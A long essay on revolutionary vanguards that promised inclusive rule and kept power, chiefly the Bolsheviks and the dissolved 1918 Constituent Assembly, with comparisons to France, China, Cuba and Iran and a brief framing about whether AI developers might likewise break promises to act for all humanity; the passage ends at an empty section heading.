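# Revolutionary vanguards that promised rule for all and kept power, and what they suggest about AI developers

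## What a vanguard is and what the Bolsheviks promised

A revolutionary vanguard is an organised minority that claims to lead a larger group because it understands that group's interests better than the group does. The word originally meant the part of an army that marches in front. The best-documented example is the Bolshevik party, the faction of Russian socialists that Vladimir Lenin led from 1903. It took power in November 1917 in the name of Russia's workers and peasants, and its successors governed until 1991. In *The State and Revolution*, Lenin (1917) called the vanguard "the teacher, the guide, the leader" of all working and exploited people. A few months earlier, in *April Theses* (Lenin, 1917), he had conceded that his party was a small minority in most of the councils of workers' delegates.

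Those councils were the soviets, made up of delegates elected by workers, soldiers or peasants. In Russia from 1905, they at first ran strikes and later acted as something like a rival government. On 8 November 1917, a day after the Bolshevik rising in the capital, Petrograd, a national congress of soviets set up a new government. The Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets' *On the Formation of a Worker and Peasant Government* (1917) gave the new government power only until an elected Constituent Assembly met to write a constitution. This was an inclusive mandate, meaning a public promise to use power on behalf of everyone or to hand it to everyone.

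Substitution occurs when a smaller body acts in place of the larger one it claims to represent. In a mild instance, the same congress claimed power for the soviets as a whole and then entrusted government to a Council of People's Commissars (Sovnarkom). Its members were all Bolsheviks, according to the Presidential Library's *The Second All-Russian Soviet congress completed its work*, partly because the Left Socialist-Revolutionaries, a peasant-socialist group close to the Bolsheviks, had refused to join. Three days after the congress closed, the Soviet of People's Commissars' *The Right to Issue Laws* (1917) gave that cabinet the job of drafting the country's laws, again only until the Assembly convened.

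Entrenchment means making the holders of power hard to remove, even when the people they claim to serve want them gone. From the early 1920s the Bolsheviks tolerated no other party, so Russians who wanted a different government had nobody to vote for. Substitution can happen without entrenchment. For example, a cabinet acts for a parliament, and few people mind because the parliament can dismiss it.

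### Lenin's case for the party, 1902

Under the tsar, Russian socialists worked illegally, in small circles that the police kept breaking up. In *What Is To Be Done?*, Lenin (1902) proposed a party of professional revolutionaries as the remedy. He was arguing mainly against the "Economists", socialists who wanted the movement to concentrate on wages and conditions and wanted workers to take control of their fate from the leaders. He gave two different arguments for such a party, one about knowledge and one about the police.

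Lenin's argument about knowledge starts from the historical claim that workers in every country, left to their own efforts, develop only "trade union consciousness", the conviction that they must form unions, fight employers and press the government for labour laws. They do not come to socialism, which for him meant seeing that their interests conflict irreconcilably with the whole political and social system. Educated members of the propertied classes, including Marx and Engels, had worked out socialist theory, so he argued that somebody had to bring it to the workers "from without". He quoted at length from Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German socialism, who held that socialist consciousness requires deep scientific knowledge and that bourgeois intellectuals were the carriers of science. In a footnote, Lenin acknowledged that some workers help to create the theory, but said they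 do so not as workers but as theoreticians who have mastered the knowledge of their age.

The argument about the police is more practical, and Lenin set it out in five propositions:

1. No revolutionary movement lasts without a stable organisation of leaders to maintain continuity.
2. The more people the struggle draws in, the more solid that organisation must be, since demagogues can easily lead the less experienced astray.
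3. It must consist chiefly of people who make revolution their profession.
4. In an autocracy, the more strictly it limits membership to trained professionals, the harder the police will find it to destroy.
5. The same restriction lets more people, from the working class and elsewhere, take part in the movement.

The fifth looks like a paradox. Lenin reasoned that if a small core took over the secret work, such as drafting leaflets and appointing leaders for each city district, the rest of the work could spread so widely that the police would give up prosecuting every copy of an illegal newspaper. He denied that the core would "do the thinking for all". He also wanted it open to workers, and said the party should pay a promising worker-agitator to leave the factory and learn the trade of revolution full time.

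Critics had already called Lenin's plan undemocratic. He replied that democracy inside a party requires full publicity and election to every office. The German Social Democrats could have both because they met in public and every member knew each politician's record. A Russian revolutionary had to hide his identity from nine out of ten of the people who would be voting on him. Lenin called internal democracy under those conditions a "useless and harmful toy", useless because nobody could practise it and harmful because trying would help the police carry out raids. He proposed that comrades rely instead on mutual confidence, and said they would "stop at nothing" to get rid of an unworthy member.

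The argument about policing is fairly strong, but it should lapse when the autocracy falls, since Lenin himself says that a party in a free country takes publicity and elections for granted. The argument about knowledge has no such limit, because if workers cannot see their real interests unaided under a tsar, a republic will not by itself change that. Lenin's substitute for elections is also a problem, because it amounts to insiders checking insiders and excludes the much larger number of people outside the core.

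By April 1917 the tsar had gone, and the case for party leadership no longer rested on the need to evade the police, only on the party's claim to superior understanding. In the *April Theses* Lenin called Russia the freest of the countries at war. In the same passage he blamed his side's weakness on the workers' "insufficient class consciousness" and the "unreasoning confidence" of the masses in a capitalist government. But at that point he recommended patient explanation, so that the masses could learn from experience.

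Historians disagree about how far Lenin's 1902 pamphlet accounts for what the party did in power. The party grew from about 24,000 members in February 1917 to some 250,000 by 1919, so the party that fought the civil war was not a small band of conspirators. But the theory worried people from the start. In 1904 Leon Trotsky, later Lenin's closest colleague in government, published a warning about where it might lead.

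### The promises of 1917

The monarchy fell in March 1917 (February by the old Russian calendar). The New World Encyclopedia's *Russian Provisional Government* describes the government that replaced it as a caretaker that would keep essential services running and arrange elections to a Constituent Assembly. Soviets formed alongside it in the cities and the army. Over the next eight months, the Bolsheviks competed for the loyalty of soldiers and workers and made three large promises about who would rule.

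One Bolshevik promise was "all power to the soviets". The *April Theses* called for a republic of soviets "from top to bottom" and said that returning from soviets to a parliamentary republic would be a step backwards. In *Lenin on Dual Power*, Lenin wrote that soviet power was of the same type as the Paris Commune, the elected city government that held Paris for two months in 1871. He said power of this type came from the direct initiative of people in their own localities, and that the armed people replaced the police and army. When the rising came, the Second All-Russian Congress of Soviets' *Proclamation to the Workers, Soldiers and Peasants* (1917) declared that all local power now passed to the soviets. It claimed the backing of the "vast majority" of workers, soldiers and peasants, and promised them peace, land, bread, workers' control over production and democracy in the army.

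The same proclamation guaranteed that the Constituent Assembly would meet on time. This was a different kind of promise, because the whole adult population would elect the Assembly, while factory owners, priests and much of the middle class had no place in a soviet. The new government repeated the guarantee within two days. Sovnarkom's *Decree on Elections for the Constituent Assembly* (1917), signed by Lenin, kept the vote on 25 November and told every soviet and election committee to make it free and legal. Lenin seemed to mean it. When the congress heard complaints that his land decree copied the programme of a rival party, the Socialist-Revolutionaries, he replied that a democratic government "cannot ignore the decision of the masses", even where it disagrees (Lenin, *Second All-Russia Congress of Soviets of Workers' and Soldiers' Deputies*, 1917).

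The Bolsheviks could hardly have kept both promises if the two bodies wanted different things. A sovereign Assembly might well have founded the parliamentary republic that the *April Theses* rejected. *Lenin, Trotsky and the Theory of the Permanent Revolution*, a sympathetic history from the Trotskyist publisher In Defence of Marxism, offers a partial explanation. It says that as late as 27 September, Lenin thought an alliance with the Left Socialist-Revolutionaries might win a majority in the Assembly, in which case the conflict would never arise. Some other Bolshevik leaders held that the masses needed to watch the Assembly at work before the party could discard it. If this is right, Lenin's promise was sincere enough, but he made it expecting to win, and some of his colleagues already saw the Assembly as a way to educate voters.

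The most ambitious promise is in *The State and Revolution*, which Lenin wrote in August and September 1917 and published in 1918. The *April Theses* had already put its main demands before the public in a few lines. Taking the Paris Commune as his model, Lenin argued that the workers must smash the existing state machine and put a different kind of state in its place:

- The people would elect every official, could recall any of them at any time, and would pay them no more than a workman's wage.
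- The armed population would replace the standing army and the police.
- Elected bodies would carry out the laws they passed and answer for the results, instead of merely talking.
- Administration would shrink to supervision and bookkeeping, which any literate person could do. Everyone would take a turn, and government would cease to be a separate profession.

He admitted that nobody could abolish bureaucracy in one step, but said the process could begin "at once, overnight". He expected the state to wither away as people grew used to living together without coercion.

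Until that happened there would be a dictatorship of the proletariat, meaning the political rule of the working class. It would bring democracy to the poor majority and use force against the former exploiters. Lenin was candid about this but much less clear about who would rule. In some passages the vanguard is the workers' party, which leads the working class, and in others it is the armed working class, which leads everyone else. He said little about what the party would do once the workers governed, and someone who knew only the book could reasonably have concluded that it would do little.

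Some of these promises were easier to catch the government breaking than others. The Assembly had an election date, and citizens could find out whether they could recall an official and what he earned. The withering of the state had no date, and Lenin acknowledged that there was no material for setting one. It depended on the exploiters no longer resisting, and those in power were best placed to judge whether that had happened.

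### Russia from 1917 to 1938

Russia's calendar ran thirteen days behind the Western one until February 1918. The dates here are Western, so the "October" Revolution falls in November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1917 | Strikes and an army mutiny in Petrograd bring down Tsar Nicholas II. The Provisional Government takes office. |
| April 1917 | Lenin returns from exile and presents the *April Theses*. |
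| July 1917 | The government puts down armed demonstrations and orders Lenin's arrest. He goes into hiding. |
| September 1917 | General Kornilov's march on Petrograd fails. The Bolsheviks win majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets. |
| 7 November 1917 | The Bolsheviks overthrow the Provisional Government. |
| 25 November 1917 | Voting for the Constituent Assembly begins. |
| December 1917 | The government founds the Cheka, a political police. The Left Socialist-Revolutionaries join the cabinet. |
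| January 1918 | The Assembly meets once, and the government dissolves it. |
| March 1918 | Russia signs a punitive peace with Germany. The Left Socialist-Revolutionaries leave the cabinet. |
| Summer 1918 | Civil war spreads between the Bolshevik "Reds" and their opponents, chiefly the anti-Bolshevik "White" armies. |
| September 1918 | The government proclaims the Red Terror. |
| November 1920 | The Red Army drives the last large White army out of Crimea. |
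| March 1921 | Sailors at the Kronstadt naval base revolt, and the Red Army crushes them. The Tenth Party Congress bans factions inside the party. |
| April 1922 | Joseph Stalin becomes the party's general secretary. |
| January 1924 | Lenin dies. |
| November 1927 | The party expels Trotsky. |
| 1929–33 | Stalin forces the peasants into collective farms. Millions die in the famine that follows. |
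| December 1934 | An assassin kills Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad (formerly Petrograd). |
| 1936–38 | The Great Terror: three show trials in Moscow, and mass executions whose victims include many of the Bolshevik leaders of 1917. |

### Four other revolutions

In June 1793 France's National Convention, an elected assembly, adopted a constitution that promised the vote to nearly all adult men, and the voters approved it. In October the Convention declared the government "revolutionary" until peace came, and the constitution went unused. The Convention's Committee of Public Safety, whose best-known member was Maximilien Robespierre, dominated the government until the Convention turned on him in July 1794.

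Mao Zedong's Communist Party won China's civil war in 1949 and has governed ever since. It came to power promising a "people's democratic dictatorship", a state that would belong to workers, peasants, small traders and patriotic businessmen. The programme it issued with smaller allied parties in September 1949 promised people's congresses elected by universal suffrage.

In July 1957, Fidel Castro and two allies in Cuba's mountains promised a provisional government that would hold general elections within a year under the 1940 constitution. Castro's forces won in January 1959, but he put the elections off, and Cuba became a one-party state.

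Ruhollah Khomeini, the exiled cleric who led the movement against the Shah of Iran, promised Iranians independence, freedom and an Islamic republic. In late 1978 he told journalists near Paris that the clergy would not govern directly. The constitution of December 1979 created the office of supreme leader, which gave a senior cleric authority over the armed forces and the elected government, and Khomeini was the first to hold it.

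### Why people who think about AI care

Leading AI developers say they are building the technology for all of humanity. Some people who study AI think one developer might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. If that happened, nobody could take the power back, so the rest of humanity would depend on the developer keeping its word. No developer has such a lead today, and a company differs from a revolutionary party in many ways. But the Bolsheviks also promised to govern for nearly everyone, and many of them seem to have believed it, which raises the question of what went wrong and whether the same thing could happen to an AI company.

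## Claiming to know what the people really want

Lenin's claim in 1902 that workers could not reach socialism unaided gave the party a reason to teach and lead them. Overruling them takes a longer argument. No Bolshevik wrote it out in full, but the pieces turn up in the leaders' speeches and pamphlets, and together they come to something like this:

1. The people have a true interest, which does not depend on what they currently think.
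2. Their present opinions, including their votes, misstate that interest.
3. The vanguard knows what the true interest is.
4. Whoever acts on a group's true interest acts for the group, even against its stated wishes.

It follows that when the vanguard acts against the people's votes, it is acting for the people. The argument is valid, so the question is whether its premises are true, and some are much more plausible than others.

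### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible for a single person. Someone about to drink from a poisoned well has an interest in not drinking, even if he thinks the water is safe. Proposals to have an AI pursue what people would want if they knew more start from the same idea. The premise is harder to apply to a whole population. The Bolsheviks claimed to act for workers and peasants together. But Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist broadly on the Bolsheviks' side, points out in *Trotsky on substitutionism* (1960) that the peasants were happy to seize the big estates and then wanted small private farms of their own, which is not socialism. He adds that workers and peasants were in open conflict once the government began taking grain to feed the towns, and that from 1918 one worker's vote in soviet elections counted for as much as five peasants' votes. Even if each group had a true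 interest, knowing both would not settle which should give way.

The second premise is sometimes true, since people do vote on bad information. Marx's general explanation was that the ruling class controls the means of spreading ideas. But anyone who relies on the premise needs a test for telling a mistaken vote from a sound one, other than whether the vanguard likes the result. The Bolsheviks never produced such a test. They took their majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets in September 1917 at face value, but when workers later turned against them, they blamed exhaustion or the influence of other classes.

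A worse problem for the third premise is that the vanguard kept disagreeing with itself. Cliff lists a series of party votes to show how democratic the early Bolsheviks were, but the same votes make it hard to believe that they shared a special insight. In 1907 every Bolshevik delegate at a party conference except Lenin wanted to boycott elections to the tsar's parliament. In April 1917 the party's Petrograd committee rejected the *April Theses* by thirteen votes to two. In January 1918, at a meeting on whether to make peace with Germany, Lenin's motion got 15 votes, Trotsky's got 16, and a motion for revolutionary war got 32. Lenin eventually won the last two arguments. A defender could say that the party found the right answer by arguing. Maybe it did, but that is a reason to protect argument, not to let a party settle questions by authority. Trotsky himself later wrote that in 1917 the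 masses were "more revolutionary than the party", which, if true, means the followers were ahead of the vanguard on the question that mattered most.

The fourth premise gets the least attention, although most of the argument's force comes from it. A doctor may understand a patient's interests far better than the patient does, but she still needs consent before she operates. Where the law lets one adult decide for another, a court can usually dismiss the guardian. People also have an interest in being able to remove their rulers, because any ruler can make mistakes or become selfish. Overriding a vote damages that interest even when the decision is right. Acting against a majority is sometimes acceptable, and constitutional courts do it regularly, but judges work under rules that the public's representatives can change, whereas the vanguard recognised no such rules.

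### Trotsky's warning in 1904

At their 1903 congress, the Russian Social Democrats split into Bolsheviks and Mensheviks, largely over how tightly to organise the party. Trotsky sided with the Mensheviks, although he had only just defended centralism. Duncan Hallas, in *Trotsky's Marxism*, quotes him telling the congress that the rules expressed the party's "organised distrust" of its own sections. A year later, in *Our Political Tasks*, he attacked the habits of mind that he thought Lenin's centralism encouraged.

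Trotsky's rule was that the party should act through the workers and never merely in their name. His main example was a small incident in which the party's Petersburg committee helped to get two reactionaries expelled from a congress on technical education. When a party propagandist later told the city's workers about it, one of them, moved, stood up and asked what they were supposed to do now, and nobody could tell him. Trotsky thought the expulsion was a good result reached in the wrong way, because the committee had acted in the workers' place. He thought it should have explained the congress to them, drafted a resolution, argued it through in the party's circles and collected signatures. It could then have presented the demand of 500 or 5,000 workers, each of whom would have known that the resolution was his own.

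He expected the same habit to spread inside the party, in three steps:

- The party organisation takes the place of the party. Committees of professional revolutionaries decide, and the ordinary members go along.
- The Central Committee takes the place of the organisation. The local committees now go along too.
- A dictator takes the place of the Central Committee.

Meanwhile, he added, "the people keep silent". Trotsky does not explain why each step should lead to the next, but the third premise suggests a reason. If superior understanding entitles the party to overrule the workers, then some party members, who presumably understand more than others, are entitled to overrule the rest of the party. The same reasoning applies within each smaller group, until one person is entitled to overrule everyone else.

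Trotsky accepted part of the doctrine. He agreed that workers had objective interests that many of them did not yet see, and he thought these interests were so powerful that workers would eventually be forced to recognise them. But he denied that a party could use those interests as a substitute for the workers' agreement. In politics, he wrote, it could count only on their "conscious organised will". It could not claim their support now because a theory of history predicted they would give it later. He also held, in a passage that Cliff quotes, that socialism would raise so many new problems that rival methods would have to compete, and that a working class able to rule society would not tolerate a dictatorship over itself.

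The last prediction was wrong, but the chain of steps proved fairly accurate. Cliff's later biography, *Trotsky*, quotes a letter that Lenin wrote in March 1922 to Vyacheslav Molotov, another party leader. Lenin admitted that the prestige of a small group of veterans, rather than the character of the membership, now determined the party's policy. He feared that even a slight quarrel among them would weaken that prestige. The party was then around the second step, seven years before Stalin completed the third.

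### Trotsky in power

By 1920 Trotsky was running the Red Army and had adopted a view he once attacked. In July he told a congress of foreign communists how the government would handle a peace proposal from Poland. He said the cabinet needed somebody to control it, and that this should be the party's Central Committee rather than the working class, which he called "an amorphous, chaotic mass". Ernest Mandel (1989), in *Trotsky's conception of self-organisation and the vanguard party*, quotes the speech as a case of substitution taken to its logical end. The admission is damaging because Mandel, a Belgian economist, was himself a leader of the Trotskyist movement.

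Trotsky made the clearest statement of this claim at the Tenth Party Congress in March 1921. A group of Bolshevik trade unionists called the Workers' Opposition wanted the unions to run industry. Alexandra Kollontai's *The Workers Opposition* (1921) presented the choice as one between bureaucracy and the "self-activity of the masses". Trotsky had called for the same thing in almost the same words in 1904, but he now told the congress that the group had made a fetish of democratic principles by placing the workers' right to elect representatives above the party. He said the party was entitled to maintain its dictatorship even when that temporarily clashed with the passing moods of the workers' democracy.

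One can test whether a mood is really "passing" by waiting a while and asking people again, which is roughly what regular elections do. The Bolsheviks did not ask again, and Soviet voters did not get another contested national election until 1989.

Three years after the congress, when he was losing his struggle with Stalin, Trotsky applied the principle to himself. He told the party that he could not honestly call his criticisms mistaken, but that nobody could be right against the party, because history had provided no other way of being right. By the 1930s he had changed his mind again. In a passage Mandel quotes, he wrote that the ban on opposition parties led to the ban on factions, which led to a ban on thinking differently from an infallible leadership.

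### Luxemburg's objections

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born leader of the German socialist left, shared Lenin's revolutionary aims but objected to his plan for the party. In *Organisational Questions of the Russian Social Democracy* (1904), she argued that it would leave all the thinking to the Central Committee and reduce everyone else to carrying out its decisions. Lenin had said that factory life taught workers the discipline a party needs. Luxemburg replied that factories teach workers to obey, and that a movement to free them needs people who choose to cooperate and can refuse.

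Her main point was that the important new tactics of the Russian movement, such as the mass strikes that began in Petersburg in 1896, had come out of the struggle itself and no committee had invented them. In the 1904 passage that Cliff quotes, she says that in these matters "the unconscious precedes the conscious". If she was right, the third premise is mistaken about the kind of knowledge the vanguard is supposed to have. Much of it does not exist until large numbers of people have tried things and seen what happens, so a central committee cannot have it in advance, however well read its members are. She concluded that the mistakes of a real workers' movement are worth more than the infallibility of the best central committee.

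She returned to the subject in *The Russian Revolution*, an unfinished essay she wrote in a German prison in 1918. She praised the Bolsheviks for daring to take power, but criticised several of their policies, including the dissolution of the Constituent Assembly, and the theory behind them. She wrote that Lenin and Trotsky assumed the party had a finished recipe for socialism in its pocket and only needed the energy to carry it out, when in fact nobody had one. A government can abolish private property by decree, she argued, but it can build the new order only by trial and error, and errors come to light only if people outside the government are free to point them out. Freedom therefore had to include people who disagreed with the government. She predicted that without elections, a free press and free assembly, public life would die out, a few dozen leaders would run everything, and workers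 would come to meetings to applaud.

Luxemburg accepted that it would be superhuman to build a model democracy during a world war, under threat from the German army. She thought the danger began when the Bolsheviks turned what they had been forced to do into a general theory and recommended it to socialists elsewhere. She was not wholly consistent, since a few weeks later, free again in revolutionary Berlin, she argued for rule by workers' councils and against a German national assembly. But her argument about error does not depend on which elected body one prefers, and it applies even to a vanguard whose members are entirely sincere.

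### The defence from exhaustion

Cliff and Mandel both accept that the Bolshevik party took the place of the working class, but they deny that Lenin's theory was the main cause.

The first is that political awareness is uneven. Some workers break strikes while others organise them, and Cliff says that if all workers saw things alike, there would be no need for leaders. A revolution will come before everyone has caught up, so some people have to lead.

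The second is that by 1921 there was hardly a working class left to rule. Cliff reports that the number of industrial workers fell from about 3 million in 1917 to 1.24 million in 1921–22, and that Petrograd lost more than half its population. The most experienced workers had gone into the army or the administration. Many of the rest lived by black-market trading, and factory workers stole and sold what they made. Lenin said that the proletariat had ceased to exist as a class. Cliff records that Alexander Shlyapnikov, a leader of the Workers' Opposition, then congratulated him on being "the vanguard of a non-existing class". Cliff compares the Bolsheviks to the last pickets in a long strike, who stay at their posts after most of their workmates have given up. The Bolsheviks also expected a massacre if the Whites won.

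We can accept the point about unevenness, because leaders can be answerable to the people they lead. A strike committee, for example, leads strikers who can vote it out. Cliff and Mandel both want this kind of leadership. Cliff compares good leaders to companions in a struggle, not schoolteachers or foremen, and says a revolutionary party should debate its policies in public, where workers can join in. Mandel says a party must keep winning its leading role democratically, with the agreement of most people, and that its programme is never infallible. These conditions are sensible, and anyone who accepts them has given up the fourth premise and therefore the case for overruling the workers.

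The point about exhaustion is stronger, at least for the civil war. A class that had shrunk by more than half and was spending its days looking for bread could hardly have supervised a government. But if exhaustion was the reason for party rule, that rule should have loosened as the workers recovered. By the official Soviet count there were more workers in 1926 than in 1917, yet the party was tightening its control. Mandel acknowledges this difficulty. He calls the party's substitution for the workers probably inevitable in the worst months, but says that the bans on other parties and on factions came after the war and held back the workers' recovery as a political force, and that the theories the leaders had built to justify party rule made the damage worse. Cliff also concedes that Lenin's centralised party of professionals had some causal connection with what Stalin built later. The defence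 therefore explains fairly well how the Bolsheviks came to rule alone, but much less well why they continued to. Their belief that they knew best probably mattered there, since it gave them a reason to think that nothing needed correcting.

### Mao's people and Khomeini's jurist

The Bolsheviks argued that the people were mistaken. Mao Zedong reached a similar result by defining who counted as the people. In *On the People's Democratic Dictatorship* (June 1949), he wrote that "at the present stage" the people were the classes to which his party was promising the new state, from workers to patriotic businessmen. He excluded landlords, the old regime's officials and supporters of the defeated Nationalist government. The people would have free speech and the vote, and they would exercise a dictatorship over everyone else, under the leadership of the working class and the Communist Party.

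In 1949 the definition of "the people" rested mostly on class, so an outsider could roughly check who belonged. Mao loosened it in his February 1957 speech *On the Correct Handling of Contradictions Among the People*. The people now consisted of the groups that supported socialist construction, and those who resisted or sabotaged it were enemies of the people. On this definition a government can hardly lose the people's support, because its opponents no longer count as part of the people. It no longer has to show that anyone's opinions are mistaken, so the second premise becomes unnecessary.

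Ruhollah Khomeini's doctrine, the guardianship of the jurist, bases the right to rule on God's law rather than the people's opinions. He set it out in lectures in Najaf, Iraq, in 1970, which his students published as *Islamic Government*. In outline, he argued that God has given a complete law, covering government as well as worship, and that someone must carry it out. In the main branch of Shia Islam the rightful ruler is the Twelfth Imam, who has been hidden from the world for more than a thousand years, and Khomeini held that God cannot have meant the law to lapse in the meantime. He concluded that authority to govern falls to whoever knows the law best and is just, which means a senior religious jurist. He compared the jurist's position to that of a child's guardian.

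Khomeini's version of the third premise is better than Lenin's in one respect, because Islamic law is an actual body of learning with recognised experts. But those experts disagreed about whether jurists should rule. Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, the most widely followed Shia jurist of the time, held that a jurist's guardianship covered matters such as the property of orphans, not the government of a country. The law should also have limited the ruler who claimed to know it, but in January 1988, nine years after the revolution that made him supreme leader, Khomeini declared that the Islamic state could set aside even prayer, fasting and the pilgrimage if its interests required it. The next year Iran stopped insisting on the superior knowledge that had justified the office. It amended its constitution so that the leader no longer had to be one of the most senior jurists, which allowed a mid-ranking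 cleric, Ali Khamenei, to succeed Khomeini.

### What could show a vanguard that it was wrong?

Even if the leaders of such a movement honestly wanted to know whether they were mistaken, they would struggle to find out. They would learn little from losing a vote, because they already believe that votes misstate the people's interest. They would also learn little from criticism by their own side if they treat it as a sign of another class's influence. At the Tenth Congress, Lenin insisted that the ideas of the Workers' Opposition were connected to those of a "petty-bourgeois counter-revolution", meaning a revolt of small property owners, which he considered a greater danger than the White armies. His critics were old Bolsheviks and trade unionists, but he treated their views as those of another class. When some of them later said that the Bolsheviks had lost faith in the working class, Lenin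 blamed the panic of philistines. Trotsky generalised the habit into a rule that any serious fight inside a party reflects a struggle between classes. Cliff objects that thinking does not work this way. He asks which class pressures are supposed to have divided Lenin from Luxemburg, and points out that scientists who share assumptions and methods still disagree.

This leaves results, which are usually easy to explain away, since a revolution always has enemies and bad luck to blame. But Hallas describes one case in which a believer said beforehand what would count as failure. In 1931 Trotsky, by then in exile, wrote that a fascist takeover of Germany would mean the political bankruptcy of the German Communist Party, which he still regarded as the true party of the German workers. Hitler came to power in January 1933, and the party collapsed without resisting, though it had a quarter of a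 million members and had won six million votes the year before. That April the executive of the Communist International, the Moscow-based body that directed the party, declared that the policy in Germany had been completely correct.

Trotsky accepted the result and gave up on the party, but he kept the theory. In 1932 he had written that a class without a party is "only material for exploitation", and that the Communist Party expresses the workers' historical interests "when its policies are correct". After 1933 he set about building a new party that would have correct policies, apparently having found no evidence that could count against the idea of a vanguard.

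It probably helped that he no longer held any office. The leaders in Moscow had much to lose by admitting a mistake, and nobody outside their circle could make them do it. A vanguard in power can avoid this problem only by agreeing in advance to let others judge it and to give up power if they judge against it. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks had agreed to something very close to that when they promised to hold the Constituent Assembly elections on time.

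## Closing and bypassing elected bodies

The Bolsheviks kept the first half of that promise. Voting for the Constituent Assembly began on 25 November 1917, eighteen days after they took power, and some 46 million men and women cast secret ballots in Russia's first free national election. According to the League for the Fifth International's *Soviets or Parliament?*, Lenin wanted to postpone the election until people could feel the effects of the new government's decrees, but most party leaders thought they could not delay it any longer.

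| Party | Votes (millions) | Share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist-Revolutionaries (SRs) | 17.3 | 37.6% | 324 |
| Bolsheviks | 10.7 | 23.3% | 183 |
| Ukrainian SRs and allies | 5.8 | 12.7% | 110 |
| Constitutional Democrats (Kadets), the main liberal party | 2.1 | 4.6% | 16 |
| Mensheviks | 1.4 | 3.0% | 18 |
| All others, mostly parties of national minorities | 8.6 | 18.8% | 116 |
| Total | 45.9 | 100% | 767 |

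The counts are incomplete, but in every version the Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote. They won Petrograd and Moscow and did very well among soldiers on the nearest fronts. They lost the villages, where most Russians lived and people knew the SRs much better. Socialist parties together took more than three-quarters of the vote, so it was hardly a vote for the old order. But the Russian and Ukrainian SRs together held 434 seats, a clear majority, and the Bolsheviks had no claim to govern alone.

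### One sitting

The Provisional Government had scheduled the Assembly to open on 11 December. On that day the Bolshevik government instead outlawed the Kadets as enemies of the people and ordered the arrest of their leaders. Lenin still praised the Assembly in public. In a speech on 14 December, printed in *Meeting Of The All-Russia Central Executive Committee* (Lenin, 1917), he said that, class war aside, he knew of no "more perfect institution for determining the will of the people". Five days later, in *On the Opening of the Constituent Assembly*, he called rumours that it would never meet "absolutely false" and said it would open once 400 deputies had registered.

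The Constituent Assembly opened on the afternoon of 18 January 1918, after soldiers had fired on a march supporting it that morning. Armed guards stood around the hall. The Bolshevik Yakov Sverdlov, who chaired the soviets' Central Executive Committee (which acted for the national congress between its meetings), asked the deputies to endorse a declaration recognising Soviet power. They elected the Socialist Revolutionary (SR) leader Viktor Chernov as chairman by 244 votes to 153, then refused by about a hundred votes to take up the Bolshevik proposals. The Bolsheviks walked out, and the Left SRs followed. At about four in the morning the commander of the guard told Chernov that his men were tired and that everyone should go home. The deputies hurried through a few measures, including a land law, and left before dawn. When they came back later that day, the building was locked.

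The Central Executive Committee dissolved the Assembly the following night, with two votes against and five abstentions. In his draft of the decree, Lenin (1918) argued that what remained of the Assembly could only be a screen for counter-revolutionaries. He also made the checkable claim that the Bolsheviks and Left SRs had an overwhelming majority in the soviets and the confidence of the workers and most of the peasants.

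Few people fought for the Assembly. The march was smaller than its organisers had hoped, and most of the marchers were students, civil servants and professionals. Workers at several large Petrograd factories protested, but Rosenberg (1985), in *Russian Labor and Bolshevik Power after October*, finds that they were most shocked that the Bolsheviks had shot at their own side.

### Lenin's theses and Luxemburg's reply

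Lenin had published his main argument for overriding the Assembly three weeks before it met. Lenin (1917), in *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*, accepted that socialists had been right to demand an Assembly while the Provisional Government ruled. He then gave several reasons why the one that Russians had just elected should not bind the revolution. Three of them carry most of the weight:

- **The lists were out of date.** The SRs submitted joint lists of candidates in mid-October and split in November. A peasant who voted SR could not choose between the right wing, which opposed the new government, and the left, which supported it.
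- **Opinion had moved.** Most people voted before they could know what the October rising meant. Since then soldiers and peasants had been throwing out their old committees and electing new ones, and the public had seen an armistice and open peace talks for the first time.
- **Soviets were better.** A republic of soviets was a higher form of democracy than a parliamentary republic, and the only one that could bring socialism with the least pain.

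He added that civil war had ruled out settling matters by formal democratic means, and that the interests of the revolution stood above the Assembly's formal rights.

The complaint about the lists is partly right. In the few places where the two SR wings ran separately, including Petrograd and the Baltic Fleet, the left beat the right. But the Bolsheviks and Left SRs together needed 384 seats for a majority, and the Bolsheviks had 183. The Left SRs would have had to win the other 201, or 62% of the seats that went to the Russian SRs. By one count they had about 40. Separate lists might have multiplied that by five, but Lenin did not try to show that they would have. The Bolsheviks had also been in office for more than two weeks when voting began, and many districts voted later, which weakens the point about opinion even though news traveled slowly to the villages.

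Even if both complaints were entirely correct, they would be excellent reasons to hold another election. Lenin did propose one, calling it the only painless way out of the crisis, but only if the Assembly first declared that it "unreservedly recognises Soviet power" and the government's policies on peace, land and workers' control. If it refused, the government would settle the matter by revolutionary means. The deputies would therefore have had to concede the main question before voters could decide it again.

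Lenin also argued that soviets were a higher form of democracy than the Assembly. This argument did not depend on how anyone voted, so a newly elected Assembly would have had no better claim to power than the old one. Lenin could fairly say that he had preferred soviets since April, but his government had also guaranteed the Assembly and justified its own power as temporary until the Assembly met.

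In *The Russian Revolution*, Luxemburg accepted the complaints about the election but argued that if the Assembly reflected the Russia of yesterday, Lenin and Trotsky should have annulled it and arranged new elections without delay. She agreed with their refusal to entrust the revolution to the existing deputies, but objected when Trotsky went on to argue from the faults of one Assembly to the faults of elected assemblies in general. In his defence of the dissolution, which Workers' Liberty reprints, Trotsky had written that the masses learn so quickly in a revolution that the "cumbersome mechanism of democratic institutions" cannot keep up, especially in a large and backward country. He also said that Marxists had never worshipped formal democracy.

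Luxemburg replied that Trotsky treated an elected body as if it never changed after its election. She argued that deputies feel pressure from outside and change their behaviour between elections. Her main example was England's Long Parliament, which started out deferring to Charles I and ended by executing him. This is a weak example because the army had expelled most of the members who wanted to negotiate with the king before the rest put him on trial. Her better argument is that active public pressure corrects the faults of elected institutions, and abolishing the institutions cuts off that pressure.

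Russians went on voting in soviet elections all through that spring, so elections were at least possible, although a Bolshevik could have objected that a country at war could not keep holding them. The Bolsheviks more likely chose not to try again because they might have lost. In *The Constituent Assembly Elections and the Dictatorship of the Proletariat*, Lenin (1919) used the SRs' own published returns, which gave his party 25%. By then he was arguing that a workers' party should take power first and use it to win over the majority afterwards. This position was more candid than the one in the theses, but it set no deadline for winning that majority.

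### The soviets in 1918

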